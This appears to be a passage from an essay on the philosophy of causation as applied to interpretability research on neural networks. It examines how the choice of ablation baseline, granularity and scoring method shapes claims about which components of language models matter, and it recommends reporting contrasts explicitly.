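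An analysis that accepts either model has to say, without qualification, that the chip's being red caused the peck, which seems wrong. Allowing every physical possibility makes the problem worse. McDonald imagines a car parked near Seattle in 1932. It is physically possible, though very unlikely, for the car to have instead travelled through a wormhole and killed the first person infected with COVID-19. An analysis that allows this possibility has to say that parking the car directly caused the pandemic.

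The obvious remedy is to count only serious possibilities. McDonald replies that a standard of seriousness must include human norms to avoid contradicting many of our causal judgments, and that causation would then depend on what people think. McDonald concludes that causation is relative to a set of background possibilities, and that once we fix the set, what causes what is not up to us. That is also a reason to reject the thesis that the choice of baseline is mere convention. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, McDonald's *How All Roads Lead to Relativism* (2025) argues that a newer analysis of causation faces the same challenge.

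This only partly answers Montminy and Russo, who already accept that relevance depends on human interests but insist that these interests are general and don't change from one conversation to the next. McDonald has identified a drawback that they are willing to accept. Their position has a different problem when we apply it to networks. People broadly agree about what gardeners are supposed to do, but there is no comparable norm for the output of an attention head.

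Part of McDonald's argument also fails for neural networks. McDonald denies that a single model could cover every possibility and gives the example of gas in a cylinder. If the piston is locked, its position determines the volume, which affects the pressure. If the piston is free, the weight on it determines the pressure, which affects the volume. So locking or freeing the piston reverses the direction of dependence between pressure and volume. In the transformers discussed here, later layers depend on earlier ones whatever values we write in, so one set of equations covers all those values. It is simply true that the squared readout would return 25 if its component were 0.

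The relativity returns when we describe activations by what they represent. Some heads in GPT-2 small carry a signal about which name to avoid. On a prompt where the right answer is "John", we can ask whether the model would have answered "Mary" if these heads had carried their signal from a prompt where "Mary" is right. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it did with one such prompt but not with another. The answer depends on which prompts we count as possible, just as Alice's response to a red chip depends on which reds are possible.

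An invariantist can appeal to the network's training data, which has no counterpart in everyday cases. A rule that counted only the values a component takes on that data would depend on the network's history, not on anyone's interests. It would contradict the judgment of an engineer who asks about deletion, but an invariantist could accept that. The rule would still have to specify which data to use when developers train a model in several stages, and it would still give only a yes-or-no answer. Even so, it is a more serious rival to pluralism than any rule McDonald considers for ordinary causation.

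### One curve behind many contrasts

When Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the core neurons' signal, the effect of some later neurons on the verdict changed direction. This pattern may be another fact that doesn't depend on a baseline. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B opposed the right verdict by 5.7 in the unmodified model but supported it by 8.7 once the core signal was reversed strongly enough. Researchers who ablated the core in different ways could therefore report opposite roles for this neuron.

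Within the normal range, however, most later components followed a straight line. The network's weights partly predicted the slope of that line, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. An opponent of pluralism could argue that the slope is the component's real role and that different baselines only sample different points on the line.

The slope still depends on a contrast, because its unit is half the difference between the core neuron's values on a true statement and on its false partner. Other components have no single slope. For example, the squared readout falls as its component increases from 4 but rises as the component increases from 6.

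The whole curve is a better candidate. For the squared readout, it is the function (*a* − 5)², which gives the output for every value *a* of the component. We can write it down without choosing a baseline, and both the engineer planning to hard-wire the component and the engineer guarding against a fault can use it. If this function counts as a causal role, then the component has at least one role that is not relative to a contrast, and the pluralist's conclusion is too strong.

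The conclusion still holds for shorter claims, such as "the component matters" or "the component accounts for 87% of a behaviour", because these require someone to pick points on the curve and compare them. In a real network, researchers can rarely report the whole curve instead, because the output of even a single head in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, and its effect depends on every other activation that later layers receive.

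## Reporting results relative to a baseline

Researchers who cannot report the whole curve can still say which points on it they compared. Here is one of Wang and colleagues' results stated in full. In GPT-2 small, on indirect-object prompts, giving the four S-inhibition heads the outputs they produce when the two names swap roles, in an otherwise normal run, lowers the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. The short version, "these heads matter", omits five things that a complete causal claim has to state:

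- the component, and its granularity (here, four whole heads at once)
- the inputs studied
- the replacement, and how the experimenter drew it
- whether the experimenter removed activity from a normal run or restored it in an altered one
- the output measure

### The toy example in full

In the toy example, the component's value is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the rest. "This component matters" could mean any of the following claims about replacing that value in a normal run.

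| Readout | Inputs | Replacement | Output measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | All | 0 | Mean squared change | 576 |
| Squared | All | 4 or 6, at random | Mean squared change | 0 |
| Copy | All | 5, the average | Mean squared change | 1 |
| Copy | All | 5, the average | Average change | 0 |
| Copy | Only those with value 4 | 4, their average | Mean squared change | 0 |

The first two rows are both true of the same network. The squared readout's output depends on whether the component is at an ordinary value or at 0, but not on which ordinary value it has. The rows would contradict each other if we shortened them to "matters" and "doesn't matter". The third and fourth rows describe a single experiment, in which the output rises by 1 on half the inputs and falls by 1 on the other half, so the average change is 0. In the last row, mean ablation changes nothing because the component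 never varies on the inputs studied.

Restoring a value instead of removing it would make no difference here, because the toy component has nothing to interact with, unlike a head in GPT-2 small.

The output measure can be an internal feature rather than the network's final answer. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Mueller re-examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The published circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but nothing that fed into it. Mueller searched again with the same method, but measured the effect on that feature instead of on the predicted token. The new circuit contained earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

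### What agreement across baselines adds

If zero ablation and mean ablation lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion doesn't depend on the component's average output. The Gemma feature whose apparent cause disappeared under mean ablation fails this check.

Baselines can also agree because they share a fault. Under the squared readout, replacing the component's value with zero or with its mean changes the output, but the component never takes either value. Resampling, which uses values it does take, changes nothing. A researcher who ran only the first two baselines might therefore report a robust dependence. An extra baseline is most informative when it could go wrong in a different way from the others.

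Li and Subramani checked their conclusions about six tasks in five models by ablating with means instead of zeros. They had scored each model's components on 1,000 prompts per task, kept the top 10% for each prompt, and defined the task's circuit as the components kept on at least half the prompts. They did this for attention heads and MLP blocks, and separately for individual neurons. Their two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, use gradients to estimate the effect of copying activations between a prompt and its corrupted partner.

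The paper reports two quantities. Necessity is the extra accuracy a model loses from disabling the circuit rather than a random set of similar components, as a share of its normal accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy the model loses on a task from disabling that task's circuit than from disabling other tasks' circuits. The rerun used each component's average activation at each token position over corrupted prompts for the task being tested.

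| Circuit | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main conclusions held under both baselines. Circuits of heads and blocks were barely specific to their tasks, while circuits of neurons were much more specific. The accuracy losses under the two baselines also correlated strongly, at 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

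There were some exceptions. In the two Llama models, the neuron circuits found with RelP had necessities of 0.48 and 0.49 with zeros but 0.39 and 0.36 with means. In three models, neuron circuits for addition looked more specific with means. Three of the ten model-level specificity gaps for heads and blocks changed sign, though none of these exceeded 3.5 points in either direction.

In this study, the baseline affected the results less than the granularity and the scoring method did. Moving from heads and blocks to neurons reversed the conclusion about specificity. Changing the scoring method from EAP-IG to RelP cut the necessity of the head-and-block circuits from 0.56 to 0.11. A report that names only the baseline would therefore omit the choices that affected these results most.

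The check covers only part of the procedure, because Li and Subramani changed the baseline used to disable the circuits but not the corrupted prompts used to find them.

### Searching with one baseline and scoring with another

The benchmark *MIB* compares baselines for finding circuits but tests every circuit the same way, by replacing activations outside the circuit with activations from a fixed partner prompt. The benchmark fixes each prompt's partner because the partners largely define the task. For example, if the partner replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

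The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. One of its scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. The table compares the circuits that one gradient-based search method found using three different baselines.

| Task and model | Random circuit | Paired prompts | Means | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
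| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Searching with paired prompts did best on all three, by a wide margin on GPT-2 small. *MIB* treats this as expected, because the search then resembles the test. The fitted constants also only approximated optimal ablation.

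Another part of the benchmark removes the advantage a search gets from using the same baseline as the test. It uses a network trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task and scores how well each search separates that circuit's connections from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Means scored 0.78, fitted constants 0.77 and paired prompts 0.73, so the order reversed. The differences are small and come from a single network, but they are a reason to read the table as ranking how well each search predicts a paired-prompt test, rather than ranking baselines in general.

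*MIB* also uses two output measures, one for how well a circuit performs and one for how closely it matches the full model. If a circuit reaches 120% of the full model's performance, the extra 20% improves its result on the first measure and worsens it on the second.

### Ablating by random and worst-case amounts

Some researchers want a stricter test for calling components unimportant than removing them all at once, because their effects can cancel. Suppose component A adds 3 to the output and component B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, although removing either one alone changes it by 3.

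In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed that the output should survive the ablation of unimportant components by any amount and in any combination. Their components are pieces of the network's weights. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. For each input, a second network estimates every piece's importance g, from 0 to 1. They then multiply the piece by

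m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates to keep the output close to the original, with a penalty for rating pieces as important.

If A and B both have an importance of 0, the output changes by 3(m_A − m_B). The mean squared change is 1.5 with random amounts, but the squared change reaches 9 in the worst case, when one piece stays and the other disappears. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore also trained the pieces to withstand the worst case, which they searched for by adjusting the values of r with gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible.

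Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 58.6%. They searched for a small set of pieces that preserved this prediction with everything else removed, and found that six were enough. With only those six, the probability of "her" rose to 89.5%. It was 96.9% when they put back random amounts of the other pieces, but below 0.05% when they put back the worst-case amounts. When they searched for a set that preserved the prediction even with worst-case amounts, the search kept 150 pieces. According to them, the six pieces can produce "her" but cannot suppress other computations that favour different words.

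Another prompt shows how complete removal can mislead. The model had to close an angle bracket, and it gave the right symbol a probability of 54.7%. Removing one attention layer's relevant output pieces from the intact model lowered this to 1.5%. Removing the same pieces from a circuit of 158 pieces left the probability near 100% when everything outside the circuit was absent, so the layer looked unnecessary. With worst-case amounts of the pieces outside the circuit, the same removal lowered the probability to 2.1%, close to the result in the intact model.

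### Whether this escapes the choice of baseline

Bushnaq and colleagues say that working on weights avoids having to choose a baseline for activations. But multiplying a piece's weights by m also multiplies its output by m, so setting m to 0 has the same immediate effect as zeroing the output. The test covers every contribution from zero up to the piece's actual one. It leaves out contributions outside that range, such as a doubled contribution or, in many cases, the contribution from another prompt.

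The method can therefore share zero ablation's problem with constants. On the bracket prompt, one output piece in the last attention layer behaved like a fixed offset. Removing it destroyed the prediction, while removing the layer's other output pieces in the circuit lowered the probability only from 54.7% to 49.8%. Bushnaq and colleagues think this piece probably matters because it sets the typical size of activations, not because it computes anything sophisticated. Replacing it with its average might have left the prediction intact.

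The wider range of contrasts still makes a verdict of "unimportant" more informative. That verdict meets Northcott's condition for a well-defined claim about a set of alternatives, because every alternative tested gives the same result. The gain is smaller for a verdict of "important", since one damaging combination among a vast number is enough to produce it.

Requiring complete robustness would also be too strict. Suppose a network has 100 idle circuits, of which 50 each add 0.1 to the output and 50 each subtract 0.1. Their total effect is 0, but a search that removes only the subtracting circuits raises the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by applying the same removal amounts across a whole batch of inputs, which makes it harder for the search to exploit coincidences in a single input.

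The test's result still depends on how long the search runs. The divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A researcher who uses this test has to report the range of amounts, whether they were the same across inputs, and the length of the search. The test replaces a single baseline with a large set of baselines that the researcher still has to choose.

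### Causes that a single ablation misses

Even a complete report cannot reveal a cause that the experiment missed. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one throw at a time suggests that neither throw caused it to break.

A network could behave in the same way. Suppose its output is A + B, capped at 1, and both components equal 1. Replacing either one with any value of 0 or more leaves the output at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Backup heads are a related case, because a backup's contribution appears only after the researcher ablates the head it replaces.

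Testing every combination of heads is impossible even in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Mueller recommends also activating components in runs where they are inactive. In the capped example, if both components start at 0, setting either one to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so this test reveals both causes.

Random or worst-case amounts help only partly. They would show that A and B cannot both be unimportant, since removing both lowers the output. But if the method labels A important and keeps it intact, the output stays at 1 whatever happens to B, so the method can label B unimportant even though B alone would have been enough.

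Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add together, so removing one component still makes a measurable difference.

### Later layers that compensate

Compensation by later layers is better documented. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda studied it on ordinary training text. They measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the correct token's logit without passing through later layers. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up for about 0.3 of the loss.

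When many of the heads in the later layers of several model families were ablated, the rest of the network compensated. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. A small average effect from ablation can therefore mean either that the head did little or that the network compensated for most of what it did.

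Part of the compensation, possibly 30%, comes from the final normalisation. If S is the factor by which the network divides the residual stream before the ablation and S′ the factor afterwards, then without any other compensation

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The stream's 2% shrinkage offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

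The choice of baseline affects how often ablating a head shrinks the residual stream, which is one part of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The stream shrank on 90.7% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.8% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Stating the baseline helps readers interpret such differences, but compensation occurred with all three. Separating compensation from the head's own contribution requires another experiment that holds the later components' outputs fixed.

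### Extra runs and flattering choices

A report can state its contrast in one sentence, but testing several contrasts requires more computing time. Ablating each of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks takes 156 runs per prompt for each baseline, and resampling needs several draws to give a stable average. Testing each of the network's 32,491 connections would take that many runs. *MIB* left out exact tests for its larger models because those tests took too long. Li and Subramani limited the computing time for their check by repeating only the final ablations, not the search.

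More baselines also give researchers more chances to find one that makes their result look good. If a worthless circuit has a 5% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has a 26% chance of passing at least one. Tests with different baselines on the same circuit are not independent, so the real increase would probably be smaller. But researchers can also vary the prompts and the output measure, and in Miller and colleagues' retests, circuit scores ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on such choices.

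Researchers can choose their baselines in advance and report the results for all of them. *MIB* does this for everyone who submits a method by fixing the prompt pairs, circuit sizes and measures. It also scores submissions on a private test set, which for the indirect-object task contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

Researchers studying an unfamiliar component may not know enough at the start to choose a good baseline, as with the position signal in the indirect-object circuit. They can explore with any baseline on one set of prompts, then fix the baseline and measure the effect on new prompts.

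Choosing early prevents researchers from selecting a baseline by its result, but it doesn't make the baseline relevant to the question.
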